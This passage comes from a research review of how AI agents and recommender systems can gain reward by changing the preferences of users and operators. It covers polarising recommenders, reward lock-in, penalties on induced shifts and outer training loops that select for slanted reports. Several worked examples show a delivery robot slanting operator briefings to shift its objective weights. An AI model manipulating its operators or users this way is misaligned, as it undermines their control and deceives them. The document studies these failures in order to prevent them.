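Changing the story can also reverse most people's judgement of Bob's case. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana gives −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. Energised Diana gives 100 to a nudge and −100 to being left alone, and she wants to be nudged even when she is tired. The numbers and transitions are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge her. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not reveal which influence is acceptable. For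 objective weights, this means that a formula whose only inputs are an operator's old and new weightings can't distinguish an operator who learned something from one who was worn down.

### Fixed weights and a changing person

Initial scoring corresponds to fixing the weights before an episode. It protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he starts as a believer, three steps of conspiracies earn 300 and three steps of inaction earn −300. The system therefore keeps him a believer, even though he would return to his natural state if left alone. If he lost his belief by chance, the system would convert him back, against his wishes at that moment.

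Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again periodically may not help, because a believer will ask for more of the same. An operator who reviews the weights every month has the same problem if the past month's deliveries have kept the operator from reconsidering them.

An agent that scores outcomes by a person's initial preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. In their version, a man named Derek has the ambition, above all others, to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, and by his own judgement at the time every further step is worth −10. His initial reward function still values the poetry, so the assistant gets him to start writing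 and keeps encouraging him. The method doesn't limit how miserable he gets, because the assistant would act the same way if −10 were replaced with any lower number.

This may seem to contradict the path criterion. The person set the weights that score the episode before the agent acted, so those weights lie on no directed path from the agent's decision to its score. But the agent's actions can still affect the person, and what the person wants later can change in two ways.

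Derek's aversion can be a side effect, which the criterion doesn't rule out. The assistant's encouragement affects the poetry, which affects the score, and the assistant would score just as well if Derek went on loving the work.

In other cases a change in the person is a means to the score, because what people want affects what they do. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook soup together, and their version happens to use objective weights. A human and a robot earn 25 points for each soup, which takes three onions and one plate. The human also enjoys particular jobs, with a weight of θ on delivering onions and 1 − θ on delivering plates, so a soup is worth

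25 + 3θ + (1 − θ) = 26 + 2θ

Doing a job makes the human like it more. Each onion they deliver moves their preference θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. The robot can influence θ by standing in the human's way.

Suppose the human starts by caring only about plates, with θ = 0. Under real-time scoring, a soup is worth 26 points to the robot now and 28 if the human comes to care only about onions. The robot therefore has a reason to block the plates until the human gives up and carries onions. Carrying three onions would raise θ to 0.875.

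Under initial scoring, θ stays at 0 in the robot's calculations and it gains nothing from changing the weight as such. It still cares which job the human does. If the human passes the onions and could drop one in a pot on the way back, they might acquire a taste for it and deliver fewer plates later. The robot therefore has a reason to stop them, even where the onion would raise the game score. The path runs from the robot's action to the human's preferences, then to the human's behaviour and the score. Such a path can carry an instrumental control incentive on the person's later preferences even though the weights in the score never change. Everitt and colleagues exclude exactly this when they assume that the weights are private. (These are outcomes Carroll and colleagues reasoned out, not the behaviour of a trained robot.)

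If the weights are fixed before an episode, the agent can't get a more favourable scoring rule by influencing the person. It still has a reason to influence them if their later opinions affect anything else its score depends on. Those opinions have little such effect when an operator enters the weights and goes home, but they do matter when the operator works alongside the robot all day.

### How far ahead the agent plans

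Another way to limit influence is to change the agent's horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up reward. Some researchers had advised keeping it short, while others had found that certain kinds of influence disappear when it grows. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

An agent with a longer planning horizon can find more ways to influence a person. An agent that plans ten steps ahead cannot discover a way of changing someone that takes twenty. A longer horizon also gives the agent more time to recover what it loses by influencing the person, which is why Bob's recommender leaves him alone when it plans over two steps and converts him when it plans over three. But a longer horizon can also discourage influence if it includes losses that come later.

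Theorem 1 covers the second effect. It concerns finite, deterministic problems with two reward functions, in which the person starts with θ₀ and a particular action, available in some state the agent can reach, changes them to θ₁ for good. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that a policy π earns in the very long run, starting from s and θ. The condition is that some policy π satisfies

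r̄(π, s′, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where s′ is the state just after the change, s₀ is the starting state, ε is a positive number and the maximum is over all policies π₀ that never trigger the change. If this holds, real-time scoring creates an incentive for influence at every sufficiently long horizon. The reason is that bringing about the change takes a fixed number of steps and so has a fixed cost. A lead of more than ε per step eventually outgrows it.

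For the delivery robot, the theorem means that a large loss of points from persuasion only delays the problem. Suppose the operator prefers careful runs, worth 6 points each, and the robot could permanently change that preference to fast runs, worth 10, at a total loss of 50 points. The robot would then gain 4 extra points per run, and its total gain would exceed the loss on the thirteenth run after the change. The theorem doesn't cover Bob because he recovers when the system leaves him alone, though the calculation for him is much the same.

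Short horizons aren't safe either, as the clickbait example shows. A recommender can offer news or clickbait. Clickbait brings a higher immediate reward but leaves the user disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. A system that looks one step ahead and replans at every step always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead offers news. But if the episode has a fixed end, even a system that looks further ahead can choose clickbait. In a two-step episode, the best plan under real-time scoring is news first and clickbait last, because there are no later rewards for the disillusionment to lower.

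YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues warn that the same change could let a recommender discover how to make users addicted, which takes more than one step. Influence can also be optimal at one horizon and stop being optimal at a longer one. In one of their constructed problems, doing nothing earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

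It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video greedily, by predicted watch time for the whole session. But if engineers keep retraining such a system's predictor on the results, the procedure is a standard method for solving the long-horizon problem. Carroll and colleagues show that it converges on the long-horizon optimum if the predictions are accurate enough. They add that real recommenders filter and re-rank their suggestions and face changing conditions, so nobody knows to what extent this happens in practice. The same could apply to a robot that chooses one briefing at a time by its predicted effect on a quarterly satisfaction score.

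### Eight ways to score a changing person

If no horizon is safe, designers might choose a better rule for which of a person's states to use when evaluating a policy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules. The table shows each rule's best policy for Bob and for Derek, and the main flaw the researchers found in the rule.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Does Bob get conspiracies? | Does Derek get pushed into poetry? | Flaw |
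|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Yes | No | The agent gains by creating a person who gives higher scores |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Yes, even over one step | Yes, until the last step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Only if he starts as a believer | Yes | Lock-in, or influence away from the initial preferences |
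| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the agent | No | Yes | Gives up on helping people improve on their natural course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, with any influence forbidden | No | No | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Only while he is a believer | Yes | Clickbait, and a less capable agent |
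| Privileged reward | One state that the designers declare correct | Depends on the state chosen | Depends on the state chosen | Somebody has to choose, and the agent can still push people away from that state |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | No | No | Often allows only inaction |

Several of these resemble remedies for an agent's incentive to influence its objective weights. If the agent replans at every step from the person's current state, initial reward is essentially the TI-ignoring design. Natural shifts reward is close to scoring by the weights a person would have chosen without the agent's influence. Final reward matches the case in which the last weights an operator enters also apply to work already done, and it gives the agent the most freedom to influence the person.

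The last objective needs more explanation. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if every θ the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for all θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by θ. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that no other passing policy beats for some θ without doing worse for another. This allows influence as long as no version of the person would rather the agent had done nothing. For example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook Taylor might become prefers cooking and the teacher prefers teaching, but both agree with present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD lets the agent encourage either career.

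ParetoUD becomes very strict when applied to objective weights. If the operator could come to hold any weighting, a policy passes only if it does at least as well as inaction on every objective, because the operator could come to put all the weight on any one of them. For example, a parked delivery robot earns nothing for speed but might earn 2 points for care, since it can't hit anyone. The careful run passes with 0 for speed and 6 for care, but the fast run, with 10 for speed and 0 for care, fails even if the operator wants it and has always wanted it. ParetoUD thus rules out many of the trade-offs that choosing weights at run time is supposed to allow. Restricting the test to weightings the operator might plausibly reach would help, but someone would have to decide which weightings those are.

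### If every objective has a flaw

Designers can aim for acceptable trade-offs even if, as the table suggests, no optimal rule exists. Carroll and colleagues argue that people manage to help each other through changes of mind without a theory of which self's preferences should take priority, and that societies function despite impossibility results about combining different people's preferences. Designers will have to choose between adding value cautiously, at the risk of favouring inaction, and openly judging which influence is legitimate. If none of a system's possible actions is unambiguously good, its designers should ask whether to build it at all. They can't avoid the problem by ignoring it, because most deployed systems will influence their users anyway.

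Their examples support this modest reading, because each is a toy problem that proves an objective can fail without showing how often it would. The comparison with human helpers is less reassuring. An agent may have learned over thousands of trials which advice earns the highest rating, and a friend who helps someone change careers usually has not.

The model also can't directly express preferences about being influenced, because its reward functions score actions and states but not the change from one θ to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding this. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and propose controlling how a person's preferences change over time. They divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and ask that changes in them be coherent, well informed and endorsed on reflection, with limits on manipulation. A weighting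 that an operator enters in a hurry may reflect only short-term wants. Their proposal would detect this, unlike a single θ, but designers would have to measure reflection and manipulation, and the hard judgements would lie in choosing those measures.

Evidence from people suggests how difficult those judgements would be. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tracked people's moral decisions over several sessions and found two groups who came to rely on fewer features of each case. One could discount their later choices because they had stopped weighing all the information, or equally prefer those choices because practice had given them well-formed views. The same ambiguity arises between Bob and Diana, but here it involves real participants.

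*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies lock-in by modeling a whole population, and reports that anchoring an AI more strongly to past preferences consistently lowered the population's utility. Rapid updates to the AI's picture of what people value may offset this and partly prevent lock-in, which is a reason to ask operators for their objective weights often. But if training adds up rewards across several updates, each scored by the newest weights, the agent is back under real-time scoring and gains from influencing the operator's next answer. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) identifies a related incentive for systems that serve groups, because less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy. The delivery robot favors single-minded operators for the same reason, since an agent loses points wherever it has to compromise.

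Lock-in may not even require an agent that plans. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) represents a person's preferences as a vector w that moves a fraction β of the way towards the average features φ̄ of whatever the model produces:

w_{t+1} = (1 − β)w_t + βφ̄

If β is 0.1 and the output stays the same, about 35% of the original preference remains after ten rounds. The paper studies how the model's output and the person's preferences keep changing each other, and describes "lock-in basins", regions from which the pair settles into a fixed pattern. It does not resolve how chance differences in what a person sees affect which basin they end up in.

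## Simulations: recommenders that learn to change their users

Bob's recommender and the soup-making robot are theoretical examples. They show that an agent could gain by changing someone, but a learning algorithm might never discover how. Researchers have tested whether one would, mostly with simulated recommender systems. These usually have no objective weights for a person to set, but the agent's actions can still change a person's opinions, and those opinions affect its reward.

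Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) formally defined and simulated this kind of influence in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, first posted in 2021. In user tampering, a recommender influences a user's preferences or opinions because the change brings it more reward later.

### What the recommender cannot see

The state of a media recommender trained by reinforcement learning is typically a record of how the user responded to recent suggestions, such as clicks per category over the past hour and day. The action is the next article to show, and the reward is a measure of engagement, such as a click.

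Two users with identical records can respond differently to the same recommendation. In an example from Kasirzadeh and Evans, two students have each clicked on the same three articles about politics at their university. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because friends appeared in the cover photos. If the recommender offers both an article on federal politics, the first student is more likely to click.

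Something outside the record therefore affects what each student does next. Kasirzadeh and Evans add it to the causal influence diagram as a hidden variable, written θ here, which covers preferences, opinions, beliefs and interests without distinguishing between them. Because reading can change what interests people, an arrow also runs from each recommendation to the next value of θ. As in the earlier diagram of a system that recommends posts, a second path to reward now runs through the user, beside the direct one that the designers want the agent to use:

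recommendation → θ → later clicks → later reward

### Tampering that an agent could learn and tampering that it does

Kasirzadeh and Evans give two definitions of user tampering, because a setup can reward tampering even if some systems trained in it don't tamper. Tampering is learnable if a recommender has an instrumental goal to affect θ at some step, meaning that its recommendations can change θ and that some such change would raise its expected reward.

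A recommender exploits tampering if its learned policy π differs in at least one state from π′, the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. Even when tampering is learnable, a system might not exploit it if it trained too briefly or plans only one step ahead.

This second definition includes some influence that most people would welcome. In the clickbait example, a recommender that learns to offer news because clickbait would disillusion its users counts as exploiting user tampering. The definition is also hard to apply outside a simulator, because nobody can switch off a real recommender's effect on its users and retrain it.

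### Why most remedies for reward-function tampering fail here

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that the user is part of the recommender's environment, not its reward function, even though the user's response determines whether a recommendation earns anything. The reward function is a fixed formula, such as one point per click, and the user never alters it. A polarised reader clicks more often, but each click is still worth one point. Because θ is a parameter of the transition function, the rule for what happens after each action, Kasirzadeh and Evans describe user tampering as transition tampering.

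With a recommender, there are also no unchanged intended values to recover, because the nearest thing to an intended value is the user's own opinion, which the agent changes. In the grid world of rocks and diamonds, by contrast, the user's intended weights stayed the same whatever the agent did to the stored ones.

Three of the remedies described earlier (TI-considering planning, direct learning and counterfactual objectives) assume that the hidden parameters are uninformative about how the world will develop. A user's opinions violate this assumption because they determine the clicks that make up the recommender's state. Designers could remove all traces of past success from the state, but then the recommender could not learn which recommendations work.

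TI-ignoring planning doesn't need this assumption. However, freezing the reward function of an ordinary recommender achieves nothing, since that function never changes. The designers would first have to build an explicit model of what the user likes now, and then reward the agent for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks the agent gets. Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that anyone knows how to keep such a model up to date. If a user independently becomes interested in politics, a recommender using an old model would keep showing them few political articles. If the model learns from the user's clicks, the recommender can influence the model again.

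### Where a person who sets weights belongs

Objective weights are parameters of the reward function, so an operator's choice of weights looks like a matter for the reward-tampering analysis. But the agent affects that choice only through the operator's state of mind, which can affect the operator's other behaviour too:

action → θ → chosen weights → reward

action → θ → operator's other behaviour → reward

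Designers of a weighted agent have an advantage over designers of a recommender on the first path, because the operator enters explicit numbers. The agent can therefore plan with the old numbers without anyone having to infer tastes from clicks. The second path remains possible even if the weights never change, as with the soup-making robot.

Suppose the delivery robot's weight is entirely on speed and the operator can't alter it. During the run, however, operators who favour care stop the robot for an inspection, which loses it 3 points, while operators who favour speed wave it through. After a neutral briefing, 70% favour care, and after one slanted towards speed only 20% do. As before, any slant costs 1 point, so a fast run is worth:

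neutral: 10 − 0.7 × 3 = 7.9

slanted to speed: 10 − 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 8.4

The robot gains by slanting the briefing, a form of user tampering, whenever it would lose more than 2 points from an inspection. A path-specific objective would cover both paths if the designers marked the operator's opinions as delicate, as well as the weights.

### A recommender that polarises its readers

To see whether an algorithm would find such a strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles in a row. Each article comes from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and each click earns 1 point. Five types of user start with different probabilities of clicking:

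| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The simulation also contains a polarisation rule. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the rule multiplies their probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor that averages more than one. The same rule applies in reverse to right-wing users, and it does not affect the centrist. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped all click probabilities at 0.75 because users who clicked on everything from their own side seemed unrealistic.

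This can create a strong incentive. A recommender that always shows left-wing articles to the strong left user gets 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing article multiplies the user's left-wing click probability by 1.1. Seven of them raise it to the limit of 0.75, so showing those seven first and then 23 left-wing articles gets 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks on average. Even if each right-wing article multiplied the probability by only 1.03, showing one first would get slightly more clicks than showing none.

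The agent sees only six counts, the number of articles shown and the number clicked from each of three sources, and not these probabilities. Each training episode starts with a random user, so the agent has to infer from the clicks which user it has. It learns by tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every action in every state. Larger systems use a neural network instead of a table, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the table because it provably converges to the best policy. A network might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more.

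After training, they ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each type of user and compared the agent's reward with that of two simple recommenders. One picked sources at random throughout. The other picked at random for the first third of the episode and then always used the source with the best average so far.

With the two left-wing users, the agent's strategy had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half, it mainly showed left-wing articles, which the user was by then more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, so it had not simply learned to push everyone to the left. With the centrist, it largely followed the user's initial preferences.

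The centrist serves as a rough control, because the polarisation rule does not affect this user and the odd middle phase is absent. Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested the trained agent on four types of user not included in its training, including an extreme left-wing user with probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05. The same three phases appeared.

The comparison of rewards is less clear. The second simple recommender earned about as much reward as the trained agent. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider this worrying because repeated training kept leading to the tampering policy even though a safer one was nearly as good. But the similar rewards also suggest that the agent gained little from tampering in this environment. The size of the gain can't be determined from this comparison, because the simple recommender's random phase also shows users some opposing articles and so polarises them by accident.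 Retraining the agent with the polarisation rule switched off would have measured the gain directly and matched the second definition of tampering more closely.

### What the polarisation rule settles in advance

The rule ensures that the agent can change its users and, if the factor is large enough, that it gains by doing so. The experiment therefore tests only whether Q-learning will find and use a rewarding form of influence that the programmers built in. It does so from clicks alone, so a designer can't assume that a recommender will miss such an opportunity just because it has no information about users' opinions.

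The simulation provides no evidence that real readers respond like this. Its rule is based on research, including a 2018 study by Bail and colleagues, which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarisation. The simulation represents this as a permanent increase in users' clicks on articles from their own side. Its users never tire of politics, hear about it elsewhere or leave after seven articles they dislike, so the agent loses only a few clicks in the middle phase. On a real platform, some readers might leave during that phase.

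Kasirzadeh and Evans say their model is greatly simplified and call for longer episodes, more kinds of content and users whose opinions also change because of outside influences. A thesis inspired by their work, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), draws on a model in which political opinion varies along a continuous spectrum.

They also propose a design that resembles a multi-objective agent, with separate components representing readers, content creators and society. Every component except the readers' would use reinforcement learning, so the system would no longer plan long-term to get clicks. It might still have some incentive to influence readers, because a component that plans on behalf of creators could gain by giving readers a taste for those creators' work.

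### Penalising shifts in preference

If a recommender's influence is hard to remove, designers could at least measure it before release and penalize the system for it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) develops a method for this. In its model, each user has a preference vector u, each item has a vector x, and the user's engagement with an item is u·x. A standard recommender uses real-time scoring, which measures engagement with the user's current u, so it isn't penalized for overwriting the user's preferences.

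Carroll and colleagues first predict how a new recommender would change people. They train a neural network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's next preferences, and an assumed formula turns these into predicted choices, which the designers can check against the record. The network can then simulate the same users with a recommender that nobody has deployed yet.

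The second step is to decide which changes to penalise. Instead of defining harmful changes, Carroll and colleagues define two reference points that they consider fairly safe. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. The new objective is

engagement under current preferences + ν₁ × engagement under initial preferences + ν₂ × engagement under natural preferences

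All three terms score the same chosen items, and the experiments gave them equal weight. If a recommender leads people to enjoy things they would otherwise have disliked, it scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

The simulated users drift towards preferences that they expect the recommender's offerings to satisfy. Their preferences are directions on a circle and start near 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices more predictable when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users there. They trained the prediction network on 7,500 interaction records of ten steps each and used another 2,500 to check it.

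They trained some recommenders to plan only one step ahead and others to plan over the whole interaction, each with and without the penalty. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated users, for recommenders trained directly on those users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
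| Long-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-sighted, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-sighted recommender got the most engagement and drove users into one small region of the circle. Their eventual choices had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-sighted recommender left users much closer to both reference points.

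Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a commercial platform would notice it. The improvement in the sum is also less impressive than it looks, because the experimenters trained the penalised recommenders on the same sum they used to judge them. The more informative result is that the penalty still worked when the recommender trained only on users simulated by the prediction network. The penalised recommender then scored 15.52 with the true users, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised recommender trained the same way.

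The network was less reliable as a detector. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, while its estimate of 15.15 for the penalised one was close. It ranked the two correctly but made the worse one look much safer than it was. An auditor who used a fixed pass mark instead of comparing recommenders might have approved the unpenalised one.

The same penalty could apply to objective weights. Suppose the delivery robot's total score is its score under the operator's actual choice, plus ν times its score under the choice a neutral briefing would have produced. Using the earlier figures, a neutral briefing gives a total of 7.2 + 7.2ν and one slanted towards speed gives 8.2 + 3.2ν, so the robot briefs neutrally only if ν is above 0.25. A smaller penalty reduces the gain from influence without removing it, and designers who don't know how persuasive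 the robot is can't tell where the threshold lies. Someone also has to choose ν, which is itself an objective weight. If the operator could set it during the run, the robot might gain by persuading the operator to lower it.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the environment so that a long-sighted recommender would manipulate its users, and that not every real setting is like this. As with the polarisation rule, the experiment can't show how common the problem is.

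### Simulated users based on real behaviour

Later studies use more realistic simulated users, but they often test something other than whether a recommender plans to change users' minds. In *Understanding or Manipulation* (2022), Zhu, Qin and colleagues used a user model trained to imitate clicks in a real search log with 35,000 queries. They first showed each document on its own to a simulated user to find that user's favourites. Then they had several algorithms rank lists of five documents, and recorded the share of documents clicked and the share of those clicks that went to favourites.

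A ranking that followed users' initial preferences got clicks on 19.6% of documents, and 84% of those clicks were on favourites. A ranking designed with full knowledge of the user model to maximise clicks got them on 23.2% of documents, but only 55% were on favourites. The second ranking thus got 18% more clicks and drew users away from their initial preferences.

Three ordinary learning algorithms came much closer to the first ranking. Trained on an even mixture of data from both rankings, they got clicks on 20.1% to 20.3% of documents, with 72% to 75% on favourites. They got at most 4% more clicks than the unbiased ranking. All three became more manipulative when more of their training data came from the click-maximising ranking. A system can therefore learn to manipulate users from its predecessor's records, without exploring for itself.

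Zhu and colleagues call it manipulation whenever a user's preferences change during use and the platform earns more as a result, whatever the cause. In this experiment, the change lasts only as long as the list is on the screen, so it is more relevant to an operator choosing from a menu of policies than to one whose values shift over months. One mechanism they study is the decoy effect, in which an option becomes more attractive beside a similar but inferior one. A carefully pruned coverage set offers some protection against decoys because it leaves out any policy that is worse than another on every objective. An agent that could add such a policy to the menu might use it as a decoy. Zhu and colleagues also ran experiments over several rounds and report that algorithms that used a person's recent history changed preferences more.

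Lasting harm can also come from a recommender that doesn't plan. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulate users who choose partly from habit and partly by thinking ahead. The recommender gains a point when a user accepts a suggestion and loses one when the user rejects it. It is a bandit, which keeps a running average of the points each kind of content has earned and adapts as users change. In 200 simulations of 100,000 steps per setting, most users for whom nearly all content was addictive came to overuse the platform, while users for whom most content was not addictive gradually left it.

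Livella and colleagues then added a second module with the opposite objective. It earned points when users stayed away and lost points when they had long sessions. Overuse fell, but many users stopped visiting. Updating both modules after every interaction led more users to alternate between the platform and healthier activities. These users were simulated, so the result supports the design only if real habits work roughly as the model assumes.

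Some recent work finds weaker effects. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate 5,000 buyers of office products and 20,000 buyers of toys. Each buyer had a profile based on a real purchase history and revised it periodically as it made new choices. The researchers compared two traditional recommenders with two generative ones, which produce a code for the next item instead of scoring every item, over 15 rounds with retraining after each. The generative recommenders generally kept each buyer's suggestions more varied and made different buyers' suggestions converge more slowly.

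That is encouraging about narrowing, but Yang and colleagues measured what buyers saw, not whether a recommender gained by changing what they wanted. The buyers also kept their original profile as an anchor throughout, which may have made them harder to change than real people.

People may also resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their own preferences. Under some conditions, the recommendations eventually have no direct effect on these users' opinions, and the users are better off despite consuming less. An operator could similarly disregard the robot's briefing now and then, but one who depends on the robot for news of the roads would lose useful information.

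### Evidence from live platforms

Higher engagement on a real platform does not show that the recommender has changed its users. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a live video recommender in which a new training method raised watch time by 0.85%. The method assumes that today's recommendation affects the user's state tomorrow, but according to the survey, the original study did not separately test whether this effect produced the gain. The system also changed which videos it recommended, which could explain the gain even if users' preferences stayed the same.

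*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) separates these explanations more carefully, using a large randomised field experiment. A platform ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good, and users who saw it behaved differently for a while. The recommender learned from that behaviour and changed their feeds, and their engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. How the changes varied across content categories and users suggests that much of the lasting effect came from the altered recommender rather than from the campaign persuading people.

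User tampering is hard to detect from clicks alone, because a lasting change in what people click on may come from a change in what the system offers them rather than in their preferences. To tell whether preferences changed, researchers would need to measure them outside the feed, for instance by showing everyone the same list of articles. They would also need to randomly assign users to a recommender that plans ahead or one that does not, because a shift in opinion under a single system would not show whether the system had learned to cause it.

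## Simulations: what fixing the weights within an episode leaves open

Recommenders can gain from changing their users because the users change while the rewards are still coming in. Designers of a weighted agent can prevent this within an episode by having the person set the weights before the episode starts. But the same person usually sets them again for the next episode, after seeing how the last one went, so what the agent does in one episode can affect its weights in the next. The agent gains from this only if something in its training rewards it for both episodes together.

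Ordinary training often gives an agent no incentive to influence later episodes. *MONA* (2025) applies the path criterion to agents trained on one step at a time and proves that they have no control incentive on any later state. The same reasoning covers agents trained on one episode at a time. However, many designers add an outer loop, a second process that compares whole learners and keeps the better ones. *Non-myopia stories* gives an example with 100 programs that learn to collect stamps. An inner loop adjusts each program every 10 days, and every 50 days an outer loop copies the 50 best programs over the 50 worst. The outer loop can reward a program for sacrificing stamps now to get more in a later period, which the inner loop never does.

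### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when this happens. In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is hidden if the learner would not learn the behaviour more often than by chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even when the reward formula stays the same.

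Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous choice, which it cannot see. It receives these rewards:

| Previous choice | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now than cooperating does, but cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. The experimenters set the learning algorithm to count only the present reward, so the agent should defect. Unusually, cooperation is the failure here, because it shows that the agent has learned to give up reward now to improve its future circumstances.

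The basic learner used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes a choice more likely when it has led to more reward. The outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

The learners almost always defected without the outer loop, but with it, those in large populations often cooperated, especially when the intervals were short. Large populations contain more unusual learners that happen to cooperate, and short intervals give the outer loop more chances to copy them. Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a prediction task. A program had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one made the other less variable at the next step. Programs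 trained with the outer loop often guessed above 0.5, which increased their error at that step but reduced it later.

Cooperation appeared even when the outer loop copied learners after every step, so that its time horizon was no longer than the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner's successive actions are correlated. A learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so its present reward is higher, and the outer loop attributes the difference to the learner's current policy.

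Two further experiments tested this explanation separately from the effect of the longer time scale. When the outer loop used REINFORCE on the sum of recent rewards, cooperation appeared only if the sum covered more than one step. Q-learning with no outer loop could also fail by cooperating, through correlation alone. Because the agent tends to repeat its actions, its cooperative choices mostly follow cooperation and earn 0, while its defections mostly follow defection and earn −1/2. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, and the failure persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. But the experimenters had given these agents an artificial memory of a bad defection and a favourable starting state, and without these Q-learning always learned to defect.

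### The unit test as a choice of weights

Krueger and colleagues did not study objective weights, so applying their test to them is an inference. The delivery robot fits it closely, though. Suppose the operator puts all the weight on speed or care each morning and leaves it there all day. Each evening the robot reports on its work. As with the briefings, a slant towards speed raises the probability that the operator next chooses speed from 0.3 to 0.8 and loses the robot a point that day. Its expected daily scores are:

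| Yesterday's report | Neutral report today | Slanted report today |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Slanted | 9.2 | 8.2 |

These are the rewards in the prisoner's dilemma, doubled and with 8.2 added, with slanting in place of cooperating. On any one day, the robot earns more with a neutral report. But over many days, a robot that always slants averages 8.2, compared with 7.2 for one that never does.

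Suppose the manufacturer leases robots to many operators and, every month, copies the software of the highest-scoring robots onto the lowest-scoring ones. Each day's weights are still fixed before the day begins, and no robot's own learning algorithm optimizes for anything after that evening. Even so, the monthly copying would select for robots that slant their reports.

Chance makes this selection slower than in the original test, where each choice determines the next reward exactly. A robot that always slants outscores a neutral one only when its own operator chooses speed and the other robot's operator chooses care, which happens on 56% of days. If the manufacturer compared a single day's scores, it would often copy the neutral robot. Over 30 days, the slanting robot scores higher about 99% of the time.

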